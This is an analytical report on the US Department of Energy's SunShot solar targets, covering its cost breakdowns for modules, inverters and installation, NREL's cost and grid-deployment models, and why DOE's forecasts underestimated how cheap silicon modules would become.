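Capital here means the factory's yearly depreciation. DOE staff spread the cost of a factory over seven years, so 9 cents per watt allows about 63 cents of investment for each watt of annual production. They estimated that this was roughly half of what First Solar was spending.

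In his workshop slides, Lushetsky used the 50-cent module, which leaves slightly more for each item. He allowed 6 cents per watt for labor, enough for a factory making 100 megawatts of modules a year to employ 120 full-time workers at $50,000 each. For materials, he allowed $68 per square meter. Glass, the plastic that seals the cells and the sheet behind them already cost about $18, a quarter of that budget, not counting silicon.

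The most surprising item in the module column is the margin, which falls from 62 to 11 cents, a reduction almost as large as that for materials. DOE staff expected this saving to come from a shorter supply chain, because up to four companies in turn added a profit to each silicon module. First Solar, by contrast, brought glass and chemicals into one factory and shipped finished modules. Much of the module target therefore depended on how companies organized themselves, which laboratory research could influence only indirectly.

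Some of the 2010 columns are wrong. The three BOS lines in the table above add up to $2.20, but DOE staff put BOS at $1.48 elsewhere in the white paper. Another appendix divides the 2010 module into 24 cents of capital, $1.11 of materials, 27 cents of labor and 79 cents of margin. These add up to $2.41, but the printed total is $1.70. Lushetsky repeated the error on a slide. The module figures in the table above do add up to $1.70.

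The errors don't affect the targets, because DOE staff scaled those from the 2016 column, where the sums are correct. But they make it hard to say how large a cut each item needed. Lowering installation labor and overhead from $1.10 to 19 cents is an 83 percent cut. The white paper's itemized price list puts labor and overhead at only 57 cents in 2010, which would make the cut 67 percent.

The cost of installation labor is especially uncertain. The price list puts it at 38 cents per watt, but in the text DOE staff put it at 10 to 15 cents for their 20-megawatt example, in which a crew of 100 would work about 104,000 hours over six months. Those hours would cost 38 cents per watt at $72.85 an hour, the national average the Department of Energy paper cites for an electrician, including overhead. The 10-to-15-cent estimate implies $19 to $29 an hour. DOE staff wanted labor to fall to about 5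 cents, which would be a cut of half from 10 cents or almost seven-eighths from 38 cents.

The same passage gives a target of about 20 cents per watt for mounting and racking hardware. This appears to contradict the table, which has only 17 cents for mounting, wiring and other items together. Both numbers may come from the same budget of $50 per square meter, which is 17 cents per watt at a module efficiency of 29 percent and 20 cents at 25 percent.

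### How module efficiency changes the other targets

The standard sunlight for rating modules delivers 1,000 watts per square meter, so the cost per watt of anything that depends on area is

cost per watt = cost per square meter ÷ (1,000 × module efficiency)

Suppose that racking costs $50 per square meter. At 14.4 percent efficiency, typical for silicon modules in 2010, a square meter produces 144 watts, so racking costs 35 cents per watt. At 25 percent, it produces 250 watts and racking costs 20 cents per watt. That saves 15 cents per watt, more than a third of the entire BOS target, without any change to the racks. At 10.8 percent, the Department of Energy paper's 2010 figure for cadmium telluride modules, the same racks would cost 46 cents per watt.

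A module can therefore miss its own target and still help the plant meet the total. In the racking example, a 25-percent-efficient module priced at 65 cents gives the same combined price as a 14.4-percent module priced at 50 cents. Savings on labor and land would then make the more efficient module the better choice. The Department of Energy study describes cheap, inefficient modules and expensive, efficient ones as alternative routes to the same system price, but a fixed 50-cent target for every module doesn't account for efficiency.

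DOE staff addressed this with a separate requirement that modules reach an efficiency of at least 25 percent and last more than 30 years. In the Vision Study, the language is weaker: efficiencies above 25 percent "may be required". According to the Department of Energy, standard silicon modules then reached about 14 to 16 percent, and less common designs 17 to 21. (Whether silicon could reach 50 cents at any efficiency was a separate dispute.)

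However, an efficiency of 25 percent would not have been enough to meet the white paper's detailed targets, because DOE staff calculated the amounts per square meter at 29 percent, the theoretical limit for a conventional silicon cell. If a manufacturer and an installer met all of those amounts with 25-percent modules, the module would cost about 54 cents per watt and BOS about 51. With an 8-cent inverter, the plant would cost 13 cents per watt more than the one-dollar target. Lushetsky labeled his amounts per square meter as assuming 25 percent, but that label doesn't match his numbers, since 23 cents of materials per watt comes to $68 per square meter at 29 percent and $58 at 25.

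He was clearer about the limits of using module efficiency to reduce the plant's other costs. His goal for all non-module costs was 50 cents per watt, and he found that they would still exceed a dollar with a 25-percent-efficient module. The amounts on his chart seem to form three sets, which add up to $1.42 for 2010, $1.13 with the better module and 50 cents for the goal. If so, more efficient modules would provide 29 of the 92 cents in savings needed, or slightly less than a third. Most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, even if the white paper is right that meaningful BOS savings are impossible without higher efficiency.

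To close the remaining gap, Lushetsky listed three further cuts, all measured from the 25-percent case:

- 66 percent from fixed power costs, meaning the inverter, operation and maintenance
- 50 percent from wiring, including its installation
- 33 percent from racking hardware and other BOS components

The order makes sense because a better module reduces fixed costs the least, so they need the largest separate cut. His 50 cents is also stricter than the white paper's combined 50 cents for BOS and power electronics because it includes operation and maintenance, which are not part of the installed price.

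The boundary between power electronics and the other parts was not firm either. DOE staff considered building small inverters into each module, which could simplify the wiring on site. Nearly three-quarters of the labor hours needed skilled workers, according to Lushetsky, and electricians earned a premium. If an inverter cost 15 cents per watt instead of 10, it would miss its target, but if it also saved 10 cents of electrical work, the plant would be 5 cents cheaper. Higher-voltage systems, which DOE also proposed, would likewise shift savings from the electronics to the wiring.

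A price target also leaves out much of an inverter's effect on the cost of electricity. According to the Department of Energy paper, power electronics lose about 4 percent of a plant's output and are the dominant point of failure. Halving the loss would be worth about 2 cents per watt in a one-dollar plant, a fifth of the inverter's target. DOE staff therefore asked for an efficiency above 95 percent and a 30-year life as well as a lower price. Cheaper semiconductor switches could not have lowered the price much, since they made up 3 of the inverter's 22 cents. The circuit board, manufacturing, enclosure and magnetic parts made up the rest.

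### Rooftop targets and the place of soft costs

DOE at first allowed little extra cost for rooftop systems. In the deployment model behind the white paper, commercial systems reached $1.00 per watt by 2020, as did utility-scale plants and home systems that builders installed with a new roof. Adding panels to an existing house cost $1.40 per watt. By 2012, DOE had higher targets for commercial and home systems, which the DOE study divides as follows.

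| Part ($/W) | Utility-scale | Commercial | Residential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Power electronics | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| BOS | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The targets for panels and inverters are almost the same per watt for every type of system. A home system may cost 50 cents per watt more than a utility-scale plant, and 44 of those cents are for balance of system (BOS). Home systems are small, typically 3 to 5 kilowatts in 2010, so the cost of finding a customer, designing a system and sending a crew is spread over far fewer watts.

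The U.S. Department of Energy's *Revitalizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies*, a set of slides by the SunShot team, divides residential BOS further, into 19 cents for hardware and 65 cents for soft costs. Soft costs make up 43 percent of the residential target, a larger share than the module. They accounted for $2.69 of the 2010 system price of $5.71, and the $2.04 cut they need is almost half of the total reduction. The cost of the module has to fall from $2.15 to 54 cents, power electronics from 42 to 12 cents, and hardware from 46 to 19 cents.

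This split is also close to proportional. Scaling the 2010 prices to $1.50 would give the module 56 cents, power electronics 11, hardware 12 and soft costs (permits, sales and overhead) 71. DOE gave hardware 7 cents more than its proportional share and took most of the difference from soft costs, which therefore had to fall 76 percent, slightly more than the module's 75 percent. The slides do not show how DOE arrived at the 76 percent.

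The same U.S. Department of Energy slide lists savings of 59 cents from module efficiency and $1.02 from manufacturing. These add up to exactly the fall in the module's price, so the 59 cents can't include what a more efficient module saves on racks and labor. If DOE counted those savings at all, they are part of the hardware and soft-cost reductions. Anyone who compared the slide's steps to see which research was worth most would therefore have undervalued efficiency.

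For utility-scale plants, the Vision Study's photovoltaics chapter does not divide the 40 cents per watt for balance of system (BOS) or set a separate soft-cost target, and the price table in the study's introduction gives only totals for complete systems. The closest substitute is the white paper's detailed table, which allots 19 cents to installation labor and overhead and 8 cents to permitting, design and management. That implies soft costs of about 27 of the table's 44 cents for BOS, or roughly 25 of the official 40 at the same proportion. These figures are approximate because the labor line includes unspecified "other" costs.

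The division between hardware and soft costs was also inconsistent. The Department of Energy study counts land and shipping as "hard" balance-of-system costs and operation and maintenance as "soft", although an owner pays for maintenance after installation. A soft-cost target needs a precise list of what it covers, or a company can meet it by moving an expense into another category.

Including soft costs in a larger target, without a target of their own, mattered less for utility-scale plants than it would have for homes. Permits cost only 1 cent per watt in the white paper's 2010 estimate, and a large plant spreads its design and sales costs over millions of watts. But a developer could reach 40 cents with cheap racks and expensive labor, or the reverse, and DOE would have had no separate target to show which cost was too high.

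### Concentrating solar power

DOE divided the target for concentrating solar power into components measured in cents per kilowatt-hour. Price per watt is a poor guide for these plants because heat storage makes them more expensive to build but lets them run longer. In the DOE study's projections, a plant with parabolic mirrors and no storage costs $4.50 per watt in 2010, and a larger one with six hours of storage costs $7.87 in 2015. The price per watt rises by 75 percent, while the cost of electricity falls from 20.4 to 19.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

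The SunShot team's slides show a reduction from 21 to 6 cents across four parts of the plant. The Vision Study gives corresponding targets in physical units.

| Part | 2010 (cents/kWh) | Target (cents/kWh) | Target in physical units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar field (mirrors) | 9 | 2 | $75 per m² |
| Power plant (turbine and generator) | 4 | 2 | $880 per kW |
| Receiver and heat transfer | 3 | 1 | $110 per kW of heat |
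| Heat storage | 5 | 1 | $15 per kWh of heat |
| Total | 21 | 6 | |

This division is further from proportional than the one for photovoltaics. A proportional split would have given the solar field 2.6 cents and the power plant 1.1. DOE instead required a 78 percent cut in the cost of the solar field and a 50 percent cut in the cost of the power plant. This would make sense if turbines, which other power stations had used for decades, had less room to become cheaper. The study's dollar figures support this reading, since the power plant's price falls by 6 percent, from $940 to $880 per kilowatt. The plant's output per kilowatt rises much more, because its capacity factor goes from 25 to 67 percent.

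The parts of a CSP plant affect one another as well. In the Department of Energy study, the share of heat that the power plant turns into electricity rises from 38 to 55 percent, so each kilowatt-hour needs about 31 percent less heat and fewer mirrors. This saving from the improved turbine appears in the solar field's cost per kilowatt-hour.

Targets in physical units avoid part of this problem. A mirror company can show it has reached $75 per square meter without knowing which turbine the plant will use. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Concentrating Solar Power* (2012), a two-page program description, sets such targets for the projects DOE was funding: solar fields below $75 per square meter (down from about $200), receivers that operate above 650°C, and air-cooled power cycles with an efficiency above 50 percent. Photovoltaic installers had no official equivalent. Their target of 40 cents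 per watt became easier or harder to reach whenever the efficiency of other companies' modules changed.

DOE later used cents per kilowatt-hour for photovoltaics too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The SunShot Goals* (2018) gives an example of how utility-scale plants could reach the 2030 goal of 3 cents. In it, module prices fall from 65 to 30 cents per watt, and BOS hardware and soft costs, still combined, fall from 85 to 55. Plants also last 50 years instead of 30, modules lose 0.2 percent of their output each year instead of 0.75, and yearly maintenance falls from $14 to $4 per kilowatt. These last three changes, which would not show up in an installed price, account for roughly half of the reduction from 7 cents to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

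## The argument that existing technology could not reach the target

Although the price of solar power was already falling quickly, the Department of Energy (DOE) argued that a new program was needed because the price would stop falling before it reached the target. In the department's white paper, DOE staff predicted that the two leading kinds of module, crystalline silicon and cadmium telluride, would still cost more than 50 cents per watt after manufacturers had made almost every improvement then in sight. They considered a plant price much below $2.20 per watt within four to eight years "unlikely absent dramatically new ideas and significant investment".

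The argument was wrong about silicon. By about 2020, manufacturers could profitably sell conventional silicon modules for roughly half of the 50-cent target, and most of the changes that made this possible were incremental.

### How NREL's cost models worked

The prediction came from NREL's bottom-up cost models, which add up the costs of every production step. For a silicon module, the steps run from purified silicon (polysilicon) to crystal, wafer, cell and finished module, and each has its own costs for materials, labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment. According to Lushetsky's workshop slides, the model also adds a margin at each step of the supply chain and produces an income statement for an imaginary manufacturer.

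The silicon in a wafer is a simple example. Wafers in 2010 were about 180 micrometers thick, and sawing each one turned another 140 micrometers of silicon, the kerf, into dust. A square meter of wafer used 320 cubic centimeters of silicon, or about 750 grams, which cost $25 at $34 per kilogram. Since 17-percent-efficient cells produce 170 watts per square meter, the silicon cost 15 cents per watt. Lushetsky's most advanced case has 80-micrometer wafers made without sawing, polysilicon at $32 per kilogram, and 24-percent-efficient cells. The same calculation gives 2.5 cents per watt for that case.

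The models estimate a minimum sustainable price, the lowest price at which a manufacturer can cover its costs and earn enough to stay in business. In a later benchmark, NREL approximated this with a gross margin of 15 percent. A module that costs 22 cents per watt to make would then have a minimum sustainable price of 22 ÷ 0.85, or about 26 cents per watt. Market prices can be much higher in a shortage and lower in a glut. The purpose of the method, according to Lushetsky's slides, is to eliminate this "market noise".

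That noise could be extreme. Polysilicon sold for around $400 per kilogram on the spot market in 2008, according to slides by Woodhouse, Margolis and colleagues (2012), in *Cost Model Results for Several PV Technologies*. At that price, the silicon in the 2010 wafer above would have cost $1.75 per watt, more than the whole module cost two years later. (Many buyers had contracts at much lower prices.)

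NREL relied on manufacturers and installers for its data. According to the Department of Energy study, NREL's installation models could estimate future prices because analysts had checked them against the current prices that the industry reported. That check isn't enough, because a model that reproduces 2010 prices has the right steps and inputs for 2010, but a forecast for 2020 depends on how those inputs will change. Manufacturers also had reasons not to share their best ideas. DOE staff noted elsewhere in the white paper that materials and production methods were the core of these companies' intellectual property.

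### What the models projected

The projections for modules came from two rounds of analysis, one for the 2010 white paper and one for the 2012 Vision Study.

| Module | Main assumptions | Price ($/W) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon, 2010 | 14.4% efficient | 1.70 |
| Silicon, 2016 | 17.4% efficient | 1.05 |
| Silicon near its practical limits (white paper) | Cells about 24% efficient; 80-micrometer wafers without kerf; polysilicon at $32/kg | 0.73 |
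| Silicon, 2020, median (Vision Study) | 21.5% efficient | 1.01 |
| Silicon, 2020, optimistic (Vision Study) | More advanced cell design | 0.68 |
| Cadmium telluride, 2010 | 10.8% efficient | 0.98 |
| Cadmium telluride, optimistic (white paper) | 14% efficient; cost per square meter down 26% | 0.63 |

The 73-cent estimate comes from a physical limit and a commercial one. DOE staff assumed that mass-produced cells might reach 80 percent of silicon's theoretical efficiency limit of 29 percent. Once efficiency stopped rising, the remaining cost would be mostly glass, aluminum and other commodities, whose prices solar companies could do little about. DOE staff called this a "natural asymptote". They also expected the savings from building larger factories to shrink as the technology matured.

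The obstacle for cadmium telluride was that First Solar's modules had been stuck near 11 percent efficiency. The company's plan to reach 14 percent would bring the price to 63 cents per watt. However, the white paper's 2010 price of 98 cents per watt at 10.8 percent efficiency works out to $106 per square meter. The stated 26 percent reduction brings that to $78, or 56 cents per watt at 14 percent efficiency. The difference may come from how DOE staff treated margins, but the lower figure is about half as far from the target.

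Lushetsky's slides are also less pessimistic than the argument they supported. He estimated that silicon modules could reach 50 cents by 2030 and cadmium telluride modules by 2021, only a year after SunShot's deadline. Cheap but inefficient modules would not have solved the whole problem, because they would have made racks and labor more expensive.

Alan Goodrich, Ted James and Michael Woodhouse published their model for complete systems in NREL's *Residential, Commercial, and Utility-Scale Photovoltaic (PV) System Prices in the United States* (2012). Trabish (2012) reproduces the main results, which are the basis of the evolutionary roadmap in the Vision Study.

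| System ($/W) | 2010 | 2020, evolutionary | SunShot target | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential | 5.71 | 2.29 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| Commercial | 4.59 | 1.99 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Utility-scale, fixed | 3.80 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Utility-scale, tracking | 4.40 | 1.91 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

These projections already assumed a lot of progress. According to the Department of Energy study, analysts considered cost reductions of up to 66 percent for inverters and up to 50 percent for installation materials and labor. They also assumed that competition would push home installers' overhead and margin down to 16 percent, the level of an ordinary electrical contractor. Replacing the $1.01 module with the 68-cent one and changing nothing else would still leave a fixed utility-scale plant at about $1.38 per watt.

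The standard deviations of 5 to 8 percent in NREL's companion report describe how much 2010 prices varied between regions and sites, largely because of wages and crew experience. They do not estimate the possible error in the 2020 forecast, so they cannot be used to judge how likely the one-dollar target was. Applying 8 percent to the projected $1.71 would put one dollar five standard deviations away and make it seem practically impossible.

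The forecast was already open to doubt in 2012. According to Trabish's excerpt from the conclusion, US system prices had fallen by nearly 30 percent since late 2010, and better productivity, lower margins and lower regulatory costs, as in Germany, could cut them by another 40 percent. Together, those reductions would lower the price of a home system from $5.71 to about $2.40 per watt, 11 cents above NREL's projection for 2020, without counting any further progress in modules.

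The module forecast also had prices falling more slowly than they had in the past. The Vision Study reports that module prices fell from about $60 per watt in 1976 to about $2 in 2010, an average of 9.5 percent a year. Ten more years at that rate would give 74 cents in 2020, well below the roadmap's median of $1.01 but still above the 50-cent target. DOE was therefore right that the industry needed to cut prices faster than it had before, but wrong to think that silicon modules couldn't do so.

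### The route DOE expected

DOE staff thought a 50-cent module would need an efficiency of at least 25 percent and would "almost certainly" not contain traditional thick glass or much purified silicon. They favored thin films, layers of light-absorbing material a few micrometers thick, on a sheet of metal or plastic. Factories could make these roll to roll, coating a long sheet as it unwinds from one roll and winds onto another. Without glass, modules would also be lighter and cheaper to ship.

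Thin films seemed to have more room to improve. Commercial silicon cells were already close to their theoretical limit, while modules made of CIGS, a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium, had efficiencies of 10 to 11 percent in production and more than 20 percent in the laboratory. Thin films also had a shorter supply chain, and according to the Department of Energy (DOE) white paper, a move to them would weaken the advantage of Chinese silicon manufacturers. That gave DOE a reason to like the conclusion, though it doesn't make the technical analysis wrong.

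The plans for installation were more radical. DOE staff imagined a machine similar to a modern combine that would dig the postholes, put up the racks, mount the modules and connect the wiring. A combine could harvest 200 acres in a day, more than the site of the white paper's 20-megawatt example plant. Alternatively, a crew might unroll flexible modules across a field, the way strawberry farmers lay plastic sheeting.

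Silicon remained a possibility. An appendix lists the technical barriers for eight kinds of module, including two based on silicon wafers, for which DOE staff suggested thinner wafers and production without sawing. By 2012, DOE was less sure how to reach the target. The Vision Study mentions flexible thin films and cells with several light-absorbing layers as possibilities, but says the actual pathways "are not known today".

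### How silicon got below 50 cents

In its later benchmark, NREL found that crystalline silicon dominated the market and had the lowest minimum sustainable price of any established technology, at about 25 to 27 cents per watt. NREL used the same kind of bottom-up model as the earlier forecasts, so the difference between this figure and those forecasts can't be mainly due to a temporary glut in which manufacturers sell below cost.

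The benchmark module uses a design called PERC, short for passivated emitter and rear cell. It is an ordinary silicon cell with an extra layer on the back that reduces electrical losses. NREL's analysts knew about it. Woodhouse and colleagues list three successors to the standard cell:

- "Technology Group 1", a PERC-like cell with an efficiency of 20 to 22 percent
- "Technology Group 2", a cell of about 25 percent with all its electrical contacts on the back
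- "Technology Group 3", a cell of about 24 percent that combines a silicon wafer with thin layers of a different form of silicon

The Vision Study uses the same labels, calling its $1.01 module Group 2 and its 68-cent module Group 3. If the labels mean the same thing in both places, the industry beat both forecasts with the simplest of the three improved cells.

Higher efficiency accounts for only a small part of the price reduction. Silicon cells gained about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year during the 2010s, so a reasonable range for a module at the end of the decade is 18 to 20 percent. If a square meter had still cost as much as in 2010, that improvement would have lowered the price from $1.70 to between $1.22 and $1.36 per watt. The rest of the drop to 26 cents came from cheaper modules per square meter, which went from $245 to roughly $50, or about 80 percent less. (The comparison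 ignores inflation, which would make the real decline larger.)

A module that cost $50 per square meter no longer had to be 25 percent efficient to be cheap. DOE staff had planned for a module that cost $125 per square meter, which needed 25 percent efficiency to reach 50 cents per watt. At $50 per square meter, a module would cost 35 cents per watt even with the 14.4 percent efficiency typical in 2010.

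Cheaper silicon was part of this. If polysilicon had stayed at $32 per kilogram and wafers had used as much of it as in 2010, the silicon alone would have cost 12 to 13 cents per watt, about half of the eventual module price. Manufacturers must therefore have paid less for polysilicon, used less of it, or both. A lower polysilicon price also makes thin, kerfless wafers less important. The silicon for a sawn 2010 wafer at $8 per kilogram costs no more than that for an 80-micrometer kerfless wafer at $32.

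The main change in wafer production was a better saw. PV Tech's *Diamond wire sawing for PV* reports an industry forecast that diamond wire would become widespread for cutting wafers from single crystals and significantly reduce their cost, while kerfless wafers would gain little of the market because established sawing methods were too mature to displace. Lushetsky's slides had included both technologies. Woodhouse and colleagues estimated that eliminating kerf and thinning the wafer to 80 micrometers would save about $24 per square meter, or 10 cents per watt with 24-percent-efficient cells. The 73-cent forecast depended on those savings, but the industry did far better than that forecast largely without kerfless wafers.

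Manufacturers also took smaller margins. If NREL's 15 percent applies once to the finished module, margin is about 4 cents of a 26-cent price. If each of four companies in the supply chain takes 15 percent of its own sales, the total could be as high as 12 cents. The white paper put total margin at 62 cents in 2010. Lower margins would account for 50 to 58 cents of the $1.44 decline, more than a third, if the two analyses define margin in roughly the same way.

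The overall contribution of each cause is harder to determine because the causes affect one another. For example, larger factories buy materials more cheaply, and competition between them lowers margins. Woodhouse and colleagues attributed the unexpectedly low prices of 2012 to cheaper polysilicon, reductions in German solar subsidies and "massive excess manufacturing capacity". These market conditions were partly temporary, although factories built during a boom remain after it ends.

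### Which assumptions failed

DOE's most consequential error was its estimate of how low material costs could go. According to Woodhouse and colleagues, the materials in a 2011 module cost 57 to 82 cents per watt, with 37 to 54 cents going to the cells and 20 to 28 cents to glass, frame, plastic, wiring and the rest. These non-cell materials alone cost about as much as an entire module did at the end of the decade, so the "natural asymptote" must have been lower than DOE staff thought. Some of the decline came from more efficient modules, which produce more watts from the same materials, but efficiency did not rise nearly enough to explain it all.

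DOE also underestimated how much larger-scale production could still reduce costs. The Department of Energy study reports that larger factories reduced module costs more than any other factor between 1980 and 2001. World production capacity then grew from 1.4 gigawatts a year in 2004 to 22.5 in 2010. There was little evidence that these savings were nearly exhausted, and the white paper does not estimate how much remained.

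Silicon's long supply chain was less of a handicap than DOE staff had expected. A company that makes only wafers, or only cells, can improve that one step at enormous volume without redesigning everything else. The Vision Study puts the typical yield of silicon production lines, the share of output good enough to sell, at 93 percent or more. The yield from wafer to cell later exceeded 98 percent.

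The estimates for everything except the module were more accurate. Subtracting the $1.01 module price from the $1.71 plant price leaves 70 cents for power electronics and balance of system. Adding a 26-cent module gives 96 cents, slightly under the one-dollar target. This figure is rough because it mixes dollars from different years and ignores the larger racks that a less efficient module needs. But it suggests that the roadmap overestimated the plant price mainly because it overestimated the module price. For comparison, Berkeley Lab puts the median cost of large US plants in 2020 at $1.1 per DC watt.

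Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Woodhouse and colleagues showed that extending the price trend in either 2000 or 2008 would have predicted one-dollar modules around 2020. By 2012, actual prices had fallen well below both projections. Feldman, one of the NREL analysts, later told Power Systems Design that many forecasts had become "far lower" than earlier ones from the same sources, and that the SunShot targets looked increasingly achievable.

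DOE changed its mind too. By 2015 silicon had more than 90 percent of the market. In a workshop report, the U.S. Department of Energy (2016) asked whether incremental improvements to silicon could take prices below the SunShot goal, or whether that would require a new breakthrough. Five years earlier, DOE had thought a breakthrough was necessary just to reach the goal.

### Whether the target needed a correct forecast

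A stretch target can be useful even if the technical forecast behind it is wrong. DOE set a price and left the technology open, so either a silicon manufacturer or a company that printed thin films on plastic could meet the target. Similarly, ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026), which 38 leading solar manufacturers and suppliers prepared together, sets out what needs to improve but deliberately does not recommend detailed solutions.

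DOE also later gave up the idea of a single route. DOE's *The Role of Advancements in Photovoltaic Efficiency, Reliability, and Costs* gives the example of a home system whose 29-percent-efficient modules last 50 years and lose 0.2 percent of their output a year. This system could reach the SunShot goal for electricity cost with modules priced at almost $1.20 per watt. Equally efficient modules that lasted only 10 years and lost 2 percent a year would have to be free to meet the goal.

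Supporting alternatives to silicon was also reasonable given what DOE knew in 2010. Silicon had just been through a severe shortage, and the long-run trend pointed to 74 cents a watt. MIT's *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* calls the speed of solar's cost reduction "exceptional among technologies", so a forecaster who expected silicon's costs to fall at a more typical rate would have been too pessimistic. If those costs had stopped falling, thin-film research could have been very valuable.

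But this is a better defense of the target than of DOE's case for a new program, which depended on the claim that the industry would fall short without one. In principle, the forecast could have proved wrong because SunShot succeeded, but SunShot is unlikely to have caused the early fall in module prices. By 2012, a year after the launch, prices were already below what long-term trends had predicted, and research grants rarely change what factories produce that quickly. DOE could still have contributed to later improvements in silicon, or to cheaper installation, where progress depended more on American companies.

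An incorrect forecast can also do harm if people use it to choose what to work on. A research manager who believed that 50-cent modules had to be 25 percent efficient would have rejected an 18-percent module whose price would later fall to 26 cents, even though that module would have met the price target.

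## What the SunShot Vision Study calculated

The SunShot Vision Study calculated how much solar power the United States would build if the industry met price targets that the Department of Energy (DOE) had already chosen, and how much this would save in fuel, money and carbon dioxide emissions. DOE had started a broader Solar Vision Study in June 2009 and was still drafting it at the end of 2010. According to the SunShot study's appendix on contributors, the contributors reworked that draft to fit SunShot after the launch in February 2011. They did most of the modeling and writing between March and October of that year.

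The study's introduction calls the targets "very aggressive, but technically possible". The deployment models took the price of one dollar per watt as an input, so they could not test whether it was possible and could only estimate how valuable a plant at that price would be. In the preface, Ramesh called the scenario a "best case" meant to find the "upper bound" of solar's market share while competing technologies improved at an ordinary rate.

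### The three models

The Regional Energy Deployment System (ReEDS), an NREL model, works out the cheapest way to expand the grid. It divides the contiguous states into 134 areas and the year into 17 time slices, such as summer afternoons. For every two-year step up to 2050, it minimizes

total cost = new capacity × fixed cost + generation × (operating cost + fuel cost) + new transmission × cost of transmission

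summed over all areas, technologies and time slices. The solution has to meet several conditions. Generation plus net imports must cover demand in every area and time slice, and each area needs reliable capacity 13 to 17 percent above its peak demand. A gas plant counts in full toward this margin. A photovoltaic plant counts only for the output that operators can rely on, which shrinks as solar spreads and the most difficult hours move into the evening. The new plants then become part of the existing grid for the next step.

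ReEDS multiplies the price of a solar plant by 1.16 to account for financing and taxes, and spreads the result over 20 years. At a capacity factor of 23 percent and the study's real discount rate of 5.5 percent, a plant priced at $1 per watt has to earn about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting maintenance and grid connection. At $2.51 per watt, the price in the study's comparison case, it has to earn 12.1 cents.

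Homeowners do not buy panels to minimize the cost of the national grid, so NREL used a separate model for rooftops, the Solar Deployment System (SolarDS). It calculates hourly output in 216 regions and combines this with local retail electricity prices to find how quickly a system pays for itself. For businesses, the payback time is the number of years an investment takes to double at the project's rate of return, or 7.3 years at 10 percent. Surveys and expert estimates then give the largest share of customers who might buy at that payback time. The fraction of this share that has bought after T years follows an S-shaped curve:

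fraction = (1 − e^−(p+q)T) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^−(p+q)T)

Here p represents people who buy on their own initiative and q represents people who imitate earlier buyers. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, for example, 35 percent of eventual buyers have a system after 5 years and 84 percent after 10. SolarDS applies these fractions to the stock of suitable roofs, and ReEDS uses the resulting rooftop capacity as a fixed input.

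Seventeen time slices are too coarse to show whether a grid would work at noon on a particular Sunday in May. The Department of Energy's SunShot Vision Study therefore used GridView, a commercial program that utilities use to schedule power plants, to simulate the 2050 grid hour by hour for a year. In the simulation, supply covered demand and reserves in every hour. Operators had to curtail, or discard, 5.3 percent of wind and solar output, mostly in the West and more than half of it between April and June, when demand is low.

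This is reasonable evidence that the grid could run, but the simulation treated the country as if it had one grid operator, or perfect trade between operators, which makes balancing easier than it really is. It also left out the local distribution lines that rooftop systems feed into.

### The SunShot and reference scenarios

The study compared a SunShot scenario, in which prices fall almost linearly to the targets by 2020 and then stay there, with a reference scenario based on price projections by the engineering firm Black & Veatch.

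| Price ($/W) | 2010 | SunShot, 2020 to 2050 | Reference, 2020 | Reference, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility-scale PV | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Commercial PV | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.36 | 2.64 |
| Residential PV | 6.00 | 1.50 | 3.78 | 2.96 |
| CSP | 7.20 | 3.60 | 6.64 | 4.78 |

(The CSP plants have six hours of heat storage, except in the SunShot scenario from 2020, where they have 14.)

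The reference prices look too high for a forecast of what would happen without SunShot. DOE's white paper projected that utility-scale plants would reach $2.20 by 2016 with no new program, and NREL's evolutionary roadmap, also in the Vision Study, projected $1.71 to $1.91 by 2020. Comparing one dollar with $2.51 therefore credits the target with price reductions that DOE's analysts expected anyway.

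### Results for 2030 and 2050

| SunShot scenario | 2030 | 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rooftop PV | 121 GW | 240 GW |
| Utility-scale PV | 181 GW | 391 GW |
| CSP | 28 GW | 83 GW |
| Total solar capacity | 329 GW | 714 GW |
| Solar share of electricity | 13.8% | 26.9% |
| Yearly fuel savings against reference | $34 billion | $41 billion |
| Yearly CO2 emissions against reference | 8% lower | 28% lower |
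| Retail electricity price against reference | 0.6 cents/kWh lower | 0.9 cents/kWh lower |

Solar mostly replaces natural gas before 2030, and after that it mainly replaces new coal plants that would have been built in the reference scenario. Coal emits much more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than gas, so the yearly reduction in emissions grows from 181 million metric tons in 2030 to 760 million in 2050, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet.

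Even so, cheap solar alone would have done little to reduce emissions below their 2010 level. In the SunShot scenario, the power sector emits only 7 percent less in 2050 than in 2010, while the Obama administration's goal, cited at the start of the white paper, was an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The 28 percent figure is much larger because it is measured against the reference scenario, in which coal generation grows by a fifth over those 40 years.

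The study's cost tables also allow a rough estimate of what the target was worth. In present value, building the grid up to 2050 and running it for another 20 years costs about $3.31 trillion in the reference scenario and $3.15 trillion in the SunShot scenario. Spending on solar is $239 billion higher in the SunShot scenario, while spending on everything else is $398 billion lower, with fuel making up about half of that reduction. The net saving is roughly $160 billion, or 5 percent, before subtracting the cost of the research needed to reach the targets.

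The study's employment estimate, 290,000 new solar jobs by 2030, is weaker because it is a gross figure that doesn't subtract jobs lost in coal and gas. It also depends on American factories supplying most of the American market. The United States made only 6 percent of the world's photovoltaic modules in 2010, according to the study's introduction.

### The preliminary run of 2010

DOE had a version of the main result before SunShot launched. For the August 2010 white paper, NREL ran the ReEDS and SolarDS models assuming that utility-scale plants would cost one dollar per watt by 2020.

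| Result for 2030 | White paper, 2010 | Vision Study, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility-scale PV | 232 GW | 181 GW |
| Rooftop PV | 157 GW | 121 GW |
| Total PV | 389 GW | 302 GW |
| PV generation | 654 TWh | 505 TWh |
| CSP generation | not given | 137 TWh |
| Solar share of electricity | 14% | 14% |

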